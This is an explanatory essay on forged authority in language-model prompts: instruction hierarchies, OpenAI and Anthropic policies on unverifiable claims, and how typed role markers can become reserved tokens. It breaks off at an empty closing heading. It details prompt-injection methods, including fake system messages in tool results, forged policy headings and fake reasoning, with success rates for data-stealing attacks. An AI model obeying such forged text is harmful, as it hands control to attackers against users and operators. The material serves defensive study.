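# Spoofed system prompts and forged policy text: do language models check where instructions come from?

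## What are roles and priority orders, and what does it mean to forge them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that take in a text and produce a continuation of it. In a working product, that text combines standing instructions from the business that built it, a request from the user, and sometimes material from a search engine or email server that neither of them wrote. Model developers therefore give every message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) and train the model to prioritize some roles over others when their instructions conflict. Researchers call this priority order the instruction hierarchy.

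A ranking by source only works if the model can tell which source a text came from. Forged authority is text that arrives by a low-ranked route and imitates or claims to come from a higher-ranked source. Examples include a paragraph in a user's message that looks like part of the operator's instructions, or a sentence on a web page that reads as if the user had typed it. The success of such imitations depends on whether models judge an instruction by its real origin or by its look and wording.

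### How several messages become one text

OpenAI's guide to the message format of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, describes five roles. The system message contains settings such as the current date, the built-in tools and how long the model should reason. The developer message contains instructions from the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model. Most other formats put those instructions in the system message, which is why people call them the system prompt. User messages contain requests, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain the results of the model's searches, file reads and program calls.

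Before the model receives the messages, a fixed format called the chat template joins them in order into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. In the gpt-oss template, each message has a start marker, a header naming the role, a marker where the content begins, the content and a closing marker. After the last message, the template adds the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues to produce the reply. The markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that ordinary typing is not supposed to produce, and everything else in the sequence is plain text, whoever wrote it.

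Roles grew out of a formatting trick. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that an early language model given the question "What is 1+1?" might well have continued with "What is 2+2?", since a list of questions is a plausible text. To get an answer instead, people wrote "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it. Later models replaced those words with formal markers that software inserts, and developers added more roles as they needed them, without an overall plan. Products now also rely on roles to signal how much the model should trust each piece of text.

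A role in this sense records how a text entered the conversation. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, stated that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. If a user types "system" at the start of a paragraph, the application still assigns that paragraph the user role. The route by which a text actually entered is its channel, which the text's own wording cannot change.

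### Why some messages have to outrank others

A conversation with a model can involve up to three parties whose aims may conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the application's builder, its main user and third parties whose material the model takes in through tools. A conflict between the first two can be innocent. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer has set up a mathematics tutor that must not give away solutions, and a pupil asks for just the answer. If the pupil's message counted for as much as the developer's, the developer could not rely on the tutor to withhold solutions. Conflicts with third parties can do more damage. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, and a stranger can include an instruction to forward the whole inbox. This is a prompt injection,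 an instruction planted in the model's input to subvert what the application is supposed to do.

The trained ranking goes back to that 2024 paper, whose experiments used the now-dated GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared the models of the day to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed explicit levels of privilege, which operating systems had adopted decades earlier, with system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last. To teach the scheme, they built two sorts of training examples. For instructions that were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. When a lower instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it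 had never seen the lower instruction. The resulting model was 63% better on their measure at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt, but it also refused some harmless requests.

Both recipes grade the model on its response. Neither asks it, as a task of its own, who wrote a given line.

### The priority order as a procedure

A later OpenAI paper gives the ranking an exact form. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, which introduces a dataset for training the ranking, put the developer role between system and user, so that the order runs system, developer, user, tool. They treat the instructions of each role as a set of acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that the $i$-th role allows, counting from the top. Then, going down the roles:

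$$
B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

At each step, the procedure keeps the responses that satisfy the new role and all the roles above it. If no response does, it drops the new role's constraint and goes to the next role.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studies conflicting instructions about how a model should name the fields in structured data. In a harmless example using two of the paper's naming styles, the system message asks for camelCase, as in accountId, and the user asks for snake_case, as in account_id. There is no developer message or tool output.

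1. $B_0$ contains every possible response.
2. The system role allows only responses with camelCase names, so $B_1$ contains just those.
3. The user role allows only responses with snake_case names. No response satisfies both (provided that at least one field name has two words, since a bare "id" counts as either style).
4. The intersection is empty, the user's constraint falls away, and the model should write accountId.

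Had the user asked for the fields in alphabetical order, the intersection would have contained plenty of responses and both instructions would have held.

The formula is somewhat coarser than the policy it represents. If the user asks for snake_case and alphabetical order in one message, and both requests are treated as a single set, that set is incompatible with the system's constraint, and the formula discards the harmless request for alphabetical order along with the request for snake_case. Guo and colleagues clearly intend to drop only the conflicting instruction, so one has to apply the rule to individual instructions rather than whole roles. The formula also has no separate category for defaults, which are rules that a lower role may switch off. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to roast him, and the model should generally oblige, although a low-authority policy in the Model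 Spec advises against abuse. Sets can accommodate defaults if one writes the condition into the constraint. For example, "Use camelCase unless the user prefers something else" allows snake_case when the user asks for it.

The formula is awkward to apply to tool output. Taken literally, it means that a model should follow a web page's request to end the answer with a link, as long as no higher role has ruled links out. Wallace and colleagues counted such a request as an attack, and for training they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction it meets while browsing. Ye and colleagues likewise describe the tool role as outside content for the model to use but never obey. On this stricter reading, the lowest role cannot give instructions, so an attacker who writes a web page has more reason to make the text look as if it came from a higher role.

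### Attribution and ranking

Now suppose the user's message also contains a line, made to look like a system message, stating that the naming rule has changed to snake_case. The line came in through the user channel. A model that assigns it to the user role follows the same procedure as before and writes accountId.

Suppose instead that the model assigns the line to the system role, which then seems to contain two contradictory rules. The formula does not settle conflicts within one role, but Guo and colleagues' instructions for a second model, which checks replies, give precedence to the later of two instructions with equal authority. The top constraint is therefore snake_case. The user's request agrees with it, so the intersection is not empty, and the model writes account_id. The model has applied the ranking correctly but produced the wrong answer because it assigned one line to the wrong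 role.

Attribution assigns a piece of text to a role, which may not match the text's channel. Ranking then decides which of the attributed instructions prevails. The set formula describes only ranking, and it requires its inputs, the sets $C_i$, to have already been sorted correctly by role.

It is hard to tell from a reply which step went wrong. A model may write account_id because it misidentified the forged line as the operator's, or because it correctly identified the line as the user's and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues raise this problem about earlier experiments, in which researchers moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. That result is equally consistent with a model that misidentifies roles and one that identifies them correctly but disregards their ranking.

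Correct replies are no easier to interpret. The model may have written accountId because it correctly identified where the forged line came from. It may also have recognised a type of attack from its training, in which case, as Ye and colleagues argue, a new type could still succeed. Or it may favour whatever instruction came first. Laddha and colleagues point out that an instruction's source normally determines three things together: its position in the input, the role that carries it and its label, meaning the ordinary words that name where it comes from. In one of their trials, which involved no forgery, instructions from five sources each specified a different naming style, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the tool result, which ranked lowest. The model had called the configuration tool again before it answered, so it may have misjudged the source, ignored its rank or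 acted on the last thing it read.

Studying attribution separately requires a test that doesn't involve obedience. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) use a task called "Who Said What". They give the model a finished conversation, pick a few words that occur in it exactly once, ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result, and compare the model's preference for "yes" or "no" with the truth. The model has no conflict to resolve, so a wrong answer cannot come from bad ranking. Ye and colleagues instead use a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations which role the model assigns to each token.

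Training a model to defer more strictly to the system role improves its ranking of instructions. But if its attribution stays poor, the model will presumably also defer more strictly to forged system text.

### What a forger imitates

Many attacks on language models involve no forgery. A user who wants snake_case could argue that the camelCase rule must be an oversight, that every other program in the company uses underscores, or that the conversation is a piece of fiction in which the rule does not apply. The user makes these arguments as the user, so the model can attribute every word correctly, and the attack succeeds only if the model then lets a lower-ranked source overrule a higher-ranked one. The same is true of a demand to ignore all previous instructions, as long as it doesn't pretend to come from someone else. Edelman and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that many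 attacks try to make the model ignore or forget the hierarchy, whereas forgeries exploit it, which works only if the model respects the hierarchy.

Forgeries differ in the channel that carries them and the role they imitate. Ye and colleagues distinguish chat attacks, in which a user's message imitates the system prompt or the model's own earlier replies, from attacks on agents (models that act through tools), in which a tool output contains an invented user command. Much of the published evidence, including most of what Edelman and colleagues report, concerns tool output that imitates a user's message. These results may not apply to users who imitate the system prompt. A web page has little or no authority to give instructions, so a successful forgery makes the model treat data as a command, whereas a user can already give instructions and gains only the power to lift restrictions.

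Forgeries also differ in what they copy. In some, the attacker types strings that resemble the template's role markers, so that a tool output appears to end halfway through and a user's message appears to begin. Software that handles the template properly converts these strings into ordinary tokens rather than reserved ones, so the imitation is never exact, but Edelman and colleagues still build their main attack on it.

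Other forgeries copy a type of document that usually carries authority, such as an operator's policy or a project's configuration file. They use only a heading and an official tone, with no marker. Laddha and colleagues send the same naming rule once in the real system message and once in a user message, each time under a line that calls it operator policy. They do this to measure what the role contributes beyond the label and don't present the user-message version as an attack, but it is what this kind of forger would write.

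A forgery may also rely on writing style alone, with no heading or claim. Style is usually a fair guide to the speaker, since users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, also have a recognisable style when they reason. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in that style and put it into user messages and tool outputs to test whether a model would treat it as its own conclusion. The forged role in this case is the model's private reasoning, which the model has good reason to trust.

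The crudest method is to claim an identity outright. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues put the same command in web pages with 212 different framings, some of which were just a plain sentence stating that the text after it came from the user.

Real attacks mix these methods. The Impersonation test set in *IH-Challenge* consists of attacks that insert a fake system message delegating authority to the attacker, which combines an imitated source with a claim about a person. A model can detect the first kind of falsehood if it attends to the real role markers, which show whether a line came from the system role. The markers can't verify a user's claim to be the application's developer, which may be true, because they show only that her message came through the user channel.

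## What do developers' rules say about claims of authority that cannot be checked?

A model usually cannot ask the operator whether a pasted policy is real. It can judge only from the text, the role of the message containing it, and the rest of the conversation. Under both OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic has published for its model, Claude, a claim gains no authority merely by naming a higher source. The two companies differ more on requests for caution and on what to do when two instructions of equal rank conflict.

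### The versions in force

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, and another followed on 29 October 2026. The October 2026 update reorganised the document around five values, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its priority order, among the parts that changed. That change seems to have been small. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The detailed provisions below come from the version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, and their wording may have changed since.

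Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) dates from January 2026, and no later revision seems to have appeared.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s new constitution*, its announcement of the constitution, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

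### OpenAI's rule: an instruction ranks with the message that contains it

OpenAI assigns an authority level to every policy in the Spec and every instruction in a conversation. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. No message can override root rules. The system level belongs to OpenAI and the developer level to the operator. Guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. An instruction in a conversation has the authority level of the message that contains it, so a paragraph headed "operator policy" in a user's message has only user authority, however official it looks.

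The Spec is the only source of root-level instructions, as Mowshowitz notes of the October 2026 version. A model can therefore reject any message that claims to issue a new root rule, whichever channel it came through, without checking further.

In the first version of the Spec, OpenAI gave the example of an operator who tells the model to play a fictional character and never break the role. A user then claims to be the application's developer and asks the model to drop the character for a test. OpenAI said the model should stay in character, because a real developer could change the developer message.

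OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority to quoted passages, blocks in structured data formats such as YAML, JSON and XML, images, file attachments or tool outputs. The model should treat any instructions inside them as information. The rule goes back to May 2024, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an earlier essay by Mowshowitz, quotes it with approval. It settles how much authority tool output has, which was awkward under the set formula. It also means that a user who wraps a fake policy in XML tags to make it look more technical lowers its authority from user level to none.

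People with authority can lend it to such material. A user who writes "follow the steps in the attached file" gives the file her own level of authority, but no more. In October 2025 OpenAI added, according to its release notes, that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A coding assistant that finds a rule in a project's configuration file to name fields in snake_case can presumably follow it without asking. This is sensible, but it means that someone who can edit the file doesn't need to imitate the user to get a planted instruction followed, as long as it is the kind of instruction such files normally contain.

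People also forget quotation marks, so the rule cannot be applied mechanically. OpenAI asks the model to work out from context whether a passage is an instruction or text the writer is only showing it. The September 2025 revision clarified how to handle these implicitly quoted instructions.

### Anthropic's rule: suspicion, with more room for caution

Anthropic says Claude should give weight to instructions from three parties: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Someone's role in the conversation determines which party they count as. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator, and a developer chatting with her own application counts as a user.

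Anthropic rarely steps into conversations directly, so Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking with the company and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Operators usually speak through the system prompt, but they can also insert text into the conversation. Under Anthropic's definitions of the parties, a pasted operator policy therefore deserves the trust Claude would give a user, unless there is some sign that the operator inserted it. An operator can raise that trust in the system prompt, up to the operator's own level.

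Documents, search results and tool outputs don't count as any of the three parties, so Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user and operator want. This is close to OpenAI's rule for quoted text, but it doesn't list the formats it covers.

Anthropic also says Claude should scrutinise requests to unlock a behaviour more than requests to be more careful, whether they come from an operator or a user. If two operator instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should lean towards that one. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions by level and then by recency, so at the same level the later message takes precedence, whether it is more cautious or more permissive.

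### Four harmless cases

Take an assistant on a cooking website. Its system prompt limits it to questions about food and allows it to suggest wines.

*A pasted policy asks for stricter behaviour.* An operator permits wine suggestions but doesn't require them. A user pastes a block headed as operator policy, which rules out any mention of alcohol, and asks for a dinner menu. Under both documents, the assistant should leave out the wine whoever wrote the block, because any user may decline wine suggestions. If the block is in quotation marks or XML, the Spec requires the model to infer that the user wants it applied, but she would hardly have pasted it otherwise.

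The answer changes if the operator requires something that the pasted policy forbids. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to list allergens with every recipe, and the pasted policy bans all health information. Under the Spec, the operator's instruction outranks the pasted policy. Anthropic's preference for caution shouldn't lead Claude to follow the policy either. Leaving out the allergens may look cautious because the assistant does less, but a user who isn't warned may get hurt. Claude still has to judge for itself whether the omission is cautious.

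Suppose instead that the pasted policy allows questions on any subject, and the user wants help with a tax form. The policy has user authority at most and contradicts the operator's limit, so the assistant should decline under either document. Anthropic adds that Claude should tell the user what it can't help with, so that he can look elsewhere.

The texts give less guidance when the system prompt describes a cooking assistant but doesn't exclude other topics. Anthropic says Claude can typically help with a general coding question on a customer-service product, because the operator would probably want it to. A tax question on a cooking site is further from the operator's business, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the assistant should answer it. The pasted block adds no permission in either case, so if the assistant helps, it should be because the operator would plausibly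 approve.

A developer pastes her cooking bot's system prompt into a general-purpose assistant and asks why the bot keeps recommending fish. The pasted text is full of commands addressed to a model, including one to discuss only food. The assistant should analyse these commands without obeying them. OpenAI's rule on quoted or implicitly quoted text and Anthropic's rule on shared documents both lead to this result. It would be a mistake for the assistant to answer as the cooking bot, or to treat the paste as an attack and refuse to discuss it.

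If she pastes the prompt without a question, neither text makes clear what she wants. She may want a critique, or she may want the assistant to try out the role, which she is allowed to request as a user. The assistant can ask her which in a single message.

Halfway through a conversation, the cooking site's software adds a genuine operator instruction to the user's message, saying that the assistant may now answer questions about kitchen equipment. Under the Spec, the instruction has only user authority because it appears in a user message, and the developer has a better place to put it. Claude could give it more weight if something clearly showed that the operator had inserted it, but ordinary text seldom shows that. The permission therefore fails, although a restriction relayed the same way would usually have worked.

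This drawback of the rule affects honest operators. They can avoid it by stating in the system prompt, for example, that lines with a certain heading come from the site. This is a valid delegation under both documents. But anyone who learns the heading can then use it to pass off their own text as the site's, unless the software removes the heading from user messages.

### Why a request for caution passes more easily

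One argument for the asymmetry compares costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is genuine, $L$ the loss from ignoring a genuine one and $H$ the harm from obeying a forged one. Obeying is the better bet when $pL > (1-p)H$, that is, when

$$
p > \frac{H}{H+L}
$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that obeying a forged ban on wine does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real one does 4. Then a 20% chance that the ban is genuine is enough to justify obeying it. Now suppose that acting on a forged permission could do 20 units of harm and ignoring a real one does 1. Then the chance that the permission is genuine has to exceed about 95%. The same heading on the same block can therefore be enough evidence for one request and far too little for another.

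In the cooking case, the model doesn't need to estimate $p$. The user could have asked for no wine on her own behalf, so the claim to speak for the operator doesn't change the outcome. This argument is better than comparing consequences because a persuasive forgery can't distort it, but it applies only when the user was free to make the request herself and bears the consequences.

Tool output meets neither condition. A web page might contain a notice, presented as operator policy, that assistants must not summarise the page or must end the task. If the model obeys, a stranger has stopped the user's work, even though obeying looks cautious. A competitor could use such a notice against a shop's customers, or a company could use one against anyone comparing its prices. If the agent runs unattended, nobody may notice for hours. Under both documents the notice is information without authority,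 so it may be worth reporting to the user, but it doesn't oblige the model to stop. Anthropic's preference for the more cautious request is therefore much safer for the user's channel than it would be for web pages.

Many instructions, such as a forged policy that changes field names from camelCase to snake_case, are neither cautious nor permissive. The asymmetry doesn't help with these, so the model has to decide by who outranks whom.

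### A claim can be evidence without being an order

Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to, but Anthropic doesn't want it to discard unverified claims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that setting and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Claude may give more latitude on maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people also pose as doctors to get around restrictions. How much a claim should affect Claude's response depends on the stakes. Anthropic regards some tasks as so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer, and others as fine even if most askers have bad intentions.

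Evidence of this kind affects which action is best under the existing rules, but it doesn't change the rules themselves, as authority would. A user who pastes what looks like the cooking site's staff handbook has made it somewhat more likely that she works there. The assistant might reasonably answer her food questions in a more professional register, but it still shouldn't do her taxes.

When an approval reaches Claude through another AI agent that has no power to approve the action itself, Anthropic says Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, rather than as the approval, and should check consequential approvals against whatever else it knows. Anthropic also wants Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

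A claim of authority is weaker evidence when honest people would rarely make it that way. Anyone can type a heading, and an operator with a system prompt has little reason to put policy in the user's message, so a permission that appears there is more suspicious than the same sentence elsewhere. OpenAI makes the same argument when it remarks that a real developer would change the developer message.

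OpenAI is more guarded about evidence from lower-ranked sources. The model should not let lower-ranked content change how it interprets higher-ranked instructions, so a user's note that by "food" the operator meant household matters generally should have no effect on how the model reads the operator's instructions. A rule in the October 2026 Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, also separates description from instruction. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or a test.

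### What the rules take for granted

Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, includes claims of authority among the questions that Anthropic still has to address in its document. One difficulty is that both sets of rules, like the set formula, depend on the model being able to tell which channel a text came through. OpenAI acknowledges this when it urges developers to mark off untrusted data, because without such formatting it may be extremely hard for the model to distinguish planted instructions from the developer's own. Anthropic tells Claude to match its trust to the security of each channel and never to assume that a channel is fully secure, but Claude must also be able to identify the channel to do this.

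The two documents lead to different results if the model mistakes the pasted permission for a later message from the cooking site's operator. OpenAI's tie-break leads the model to help with the tax form, whereas Claude should favour the more cautious instruction and would still decline. That protection is accidental and fairly narrow. It works only when the forgery contradicts an explicit restriction, and it works against the user when the forged text is the more restrictive instruction.

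## What reaches the model when someone types a role marker?

Software on the server converts text from users and web pages into numbers, in several steps, before passing it to the model. Depending on the server's settings, this conversion can leave a typed role marker as an imitation or turn it into a genuine one.

### From messages to vectors

An application starts with a list of messages, each with a role field and a content field, and the chat template joins the list into one string. The role markers are a matter of convention. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two models trained from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers for the beginning and end of a user message, while Zephyr-7B has a marker for each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

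A template can also change the role an operator chose. According to asimovaddendum's *Chat Templates*, the gpt-oss template turns an operator's system message into a developer message and adds settings the operator didn't write.

Next, the tokenizer splits the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number, its token id. The model uses each id to look up an input vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training, and does all further computation starting from these vectors.

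The same characters can yield different token ids. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the twelve-character marker that opens a message in the Qwen3 models. A tokenizer can convert it into one reserved token, with one vector, or into six ordinary word fragments, with six vectors. Both sequences decode to the same text, so they look identical in the server's logs.

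### Why developers reserved tokens for the markers

Mistral AI says it switched to reserved tokens for efficiency and security. A plain-text marker may take up three tokens, which is wasteful for a string that appears in every message. Users can also type the string themselves, which makes their version indistinguishable from the template's.

OpenAI had the same worry in 2023. Its note on ChatML, the message format of the early ChatGPT models, showed a conversation first with the markers as separate objects and then as one "unsafe raw string" (copied in edwardzjl, 2023, *openai's chat markup language*). OpenAI compared the danger of the raw string to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. OpenAI also hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections".

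None of this helps if typing the marker produces the reserved token, and software differs on whether it does. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken (GeneNetwork hosts a copy), stops with an error by default when it finds a reserved marker in the text. Code that PyTorch publishes for training models turns such markers into ordinary tokens. For Qwen-7B-Chat, an older model, the programmers chose convenience, and a comment in Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme* notes that the default "now has injection attack prevention off". *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who that year criticised tokenizers that recognise reserved markers in their input. He too compared the problem to SQL injection.

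Some common software still has this problem. Zhan and colleagues tested a 2025 version of vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, and found that it passed role markers in user or tool text to the model as reserved tokens.

This happens so easily because the template joins the messages into a single string before the tokenizer processes them. The tokenizer has to recognise markers in that string for the genuine ones to work, but it can't distinguish those the template added from any others. Joining the messages discards the information about where each piece of text came from. To keep that information, the server has to tokenize the untrusted parts separately, with marker recognition switched off. Whoever runs the server makes that choice, and an attacker who controls only the text can't reverse it.

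### A rule that finds the right role

If the server keeps typed markers as ordinary text, attribution is easy in principle. The model has to find the latest genuine start marker and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do this with two layers and one attention head in each. An attention head is a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models have dozens of layers with many heads each.

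In their construction, the first layer records for each token what stands immediately before it. The second layer gives a score to every position $j$ in the conversation so far and reads the role from the position with the highest score. In slightly simplified form, the score is

$$
\text{score}_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + r_j + \eta f_j)
$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", $r_j$ is 1 if a genuine start marker comes directly before it, and $f_j$ is 1 if a fake one does. Otherwise each is 0. The term $\kappa j$ favours later positions. Edelman and colleagues set $\beta = 2\kappa T$, where $T$ is the maximum length of the conversation, so that a later position can never outweigh a missing point inside the brackets. The number $\eta$ determines how much a fake marker counts.

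Suppose a tool returns a file that contains a fake start marker, the word "user" and a request to name fields in snake_case. With $\eta = 0$, the genuine "tool" at the head of the message gets two points inside the brackets and the forged "user" gets one, so the model correctly attributes the request to the tool. With $\eta = 1$, both words get two points but the forged one comes later, so the model attributes the request to the user.

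In a conversation without fake markers, $f_j$ is 0 everywhere and $\eta$ makes no difference. Training only on such conversations therefore does not push $\eta$ toward the safe value. The proof shows only that a small network can compute the correct rule, not that any trained model does.

The rule also works only if the server does not turn typed markers into reserved tokens. If it does, $r_j$ is 1 for the forged role word too, and a model that applies the rule correctly will still get the wrong role. An attack that succeeds with reserved tokens may therefore show only that the server let them through. If an attack succeeds with ordinary tokens, the model has either misidentified the source or followed instructions from a source it should have ignored.

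### The same text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment, published in September 2026, to separate these two cases. The forged text arrives in a tool result and mainly imitates the system role. The attacker controls one tool result in an otherwise normal session and replaces its content with a block that appears to end the tool's message, open a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then open a new user message. The block uses four role markers, written in the format of the model's own template.

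The test cases come from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result. In the "direct harm" cases the instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in the "data stealing" cases it is to pass on the user's data. An attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool that the attacker named. Zhan and colleagues used 400 cases of each kind and prepared every case in three versions with identical text:

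- *Reserved*: the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- *Split*: the forged markers reach it as ordinary word fragments.
- *Matched*: the forged markers are reserved tokens, as in the first version, but some ordinary words near the start of the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual.

The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers removes the reserved tokens, but it also makes the input between 7 and 33 tokens longer, and an unusual sequence of tokens can affect a model's behaviour on its own. The matched version has exactly as many tokens as the split one and keeps the reserved tokens. The value of the reserved tokens to the attacker is therefore

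$$
\Delta = \text{success}(\text{matched}) - \text{success}(\text{split})
$$

If splitting ordinary words in odd places weakens the attack, it lowers the first term and makes the measure too low. For comparison, a fourth version has no markers and names the roles in plain words. The table gives attack success rates in percent and $\Delta$ in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

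| Attack | Model | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
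| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens hardly matter, since the reserved and matched versions never differ by more than 1.7 points. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the attacker loses 39 to 66 points without the reserved tokens. Every gap except the half-point one on Qwen3-8B was statistically significant in every repetition.

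GLM-4.5 provides the clearest evidence on direct harm. It never followed the instruction when the tool result named the roles in plain words, so its handling of instructions in tool output seems sound in these cases. With reserved markers, it followed the instruction in 71.5% of them. Llama-3.1 is harder to interpret. It followed the plain version about half the time, so it may simply follow instructions in tool output regardless of their apparent source. Ordinary-token markers made the attack on Llama slightly less effective than plain words did.

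The gap also appears in AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs an agent through a multi-step task and then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. It is smaller there, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, partly because the attack succeeds less often to begin with. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, ordinary encoding reduced the attacker's success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

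### Why Qwen is different

On Qwen3-8B, the attack keeps most of its effect without reserved tokens, seemingly because of how the markers are spelled. When Zhan and colleagues capitalized only the first letter of each split marker, the attack's result on Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points, while results on the other three models changed by less than 5 points.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. With this reasoning switched off, the direct-harm attack stayed just as effective with reserved tokens, but its success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and $\Delta$ rose from 8 points to 50. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model reacts directly to a reserved marker but has to work out from the text that a marker split into ordinary tokens is supposed to begin a new message. In this experiment, reasoning mostly helped the model follow the forgery rather than notice it. Qwen3-32B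 showed a milder version of the same pattern, with $\Delta$ rising from about 18 points to 35.

An earlier study had found no effect of reserved tokens on the same model. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters, and the probability that Qwen3-8B would choose the attacker's tool fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on the markers looking like tags.

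Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of measure. Deng and colleagues selected cases in which the attack already worked, where the probability was so close to 100% that it had almost no room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same measure to their own data, the probability again barely changed for Qwen3-8B but dropped by 40 points for Llama-3.1. When they counted successful attacks on Qwen3-8B instead, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the success rate by 54 points.

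This explanation is convincing, although the two teams used different forged blocks. For their version of the earlier measure, Zhan and colleagues write the beginning of a tool call for the model and then compare the probabilities of the available tool names. A model that would have called no tool must still produce a tool name. That matters because, with reasoning off, the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B were mostly cases where the model made no tool call.

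The 54-point and 8-point differences both compare reserved markers with the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens, but the tokenizer splits those characters more finely in the 54-point comparison. Qwen3-8B apparently recognises its marker much better in the usual six fragments than in twelve single letters and symbols. The measured effect of a reserved token on this model therefore depends on how the ordinary-token version is split.

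### What the standard setting leaves out

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that converts reserved markers in a text into ordinary tokens, as in the split version of the experiment. It applies only to tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Many developers declare the markers for system and user messages special, but add the markers for tool calls and tool results to the vocabulary without doing so. The option then leaves the tool markers intact and gives no error message.

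Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option misses at least one tool-use or reasoning marker. These counts don't measure how many products use the affected models with untrusted tool output, or how many of those products turn the option on.

Zhan and colleagues showed in laboratory tests that the omission matters. They built a forged block from the missed tool markers alone, so that one tool result seemed to end and a second to begin. Reserved tokens raised this attack's success rate by 9 to 20 points on the four models tested. The attack was much less effective overall than the fake system message, as expected, because a second tool result carries no more authority than the first.

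Their own remedy is to tokenize untrusted text separately and treat every reserved marker in it as ordinary text, however the configuration file classifies it. On 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo, this produced the same tokens as the normal procedure. The tokens change only in texts that contain a marker, such as a manual on chat templates, and the wording stays the same. The defence is incomplete, because an attacker who stops using the exact markers can regain most of the lost success.

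### What the vector contributes

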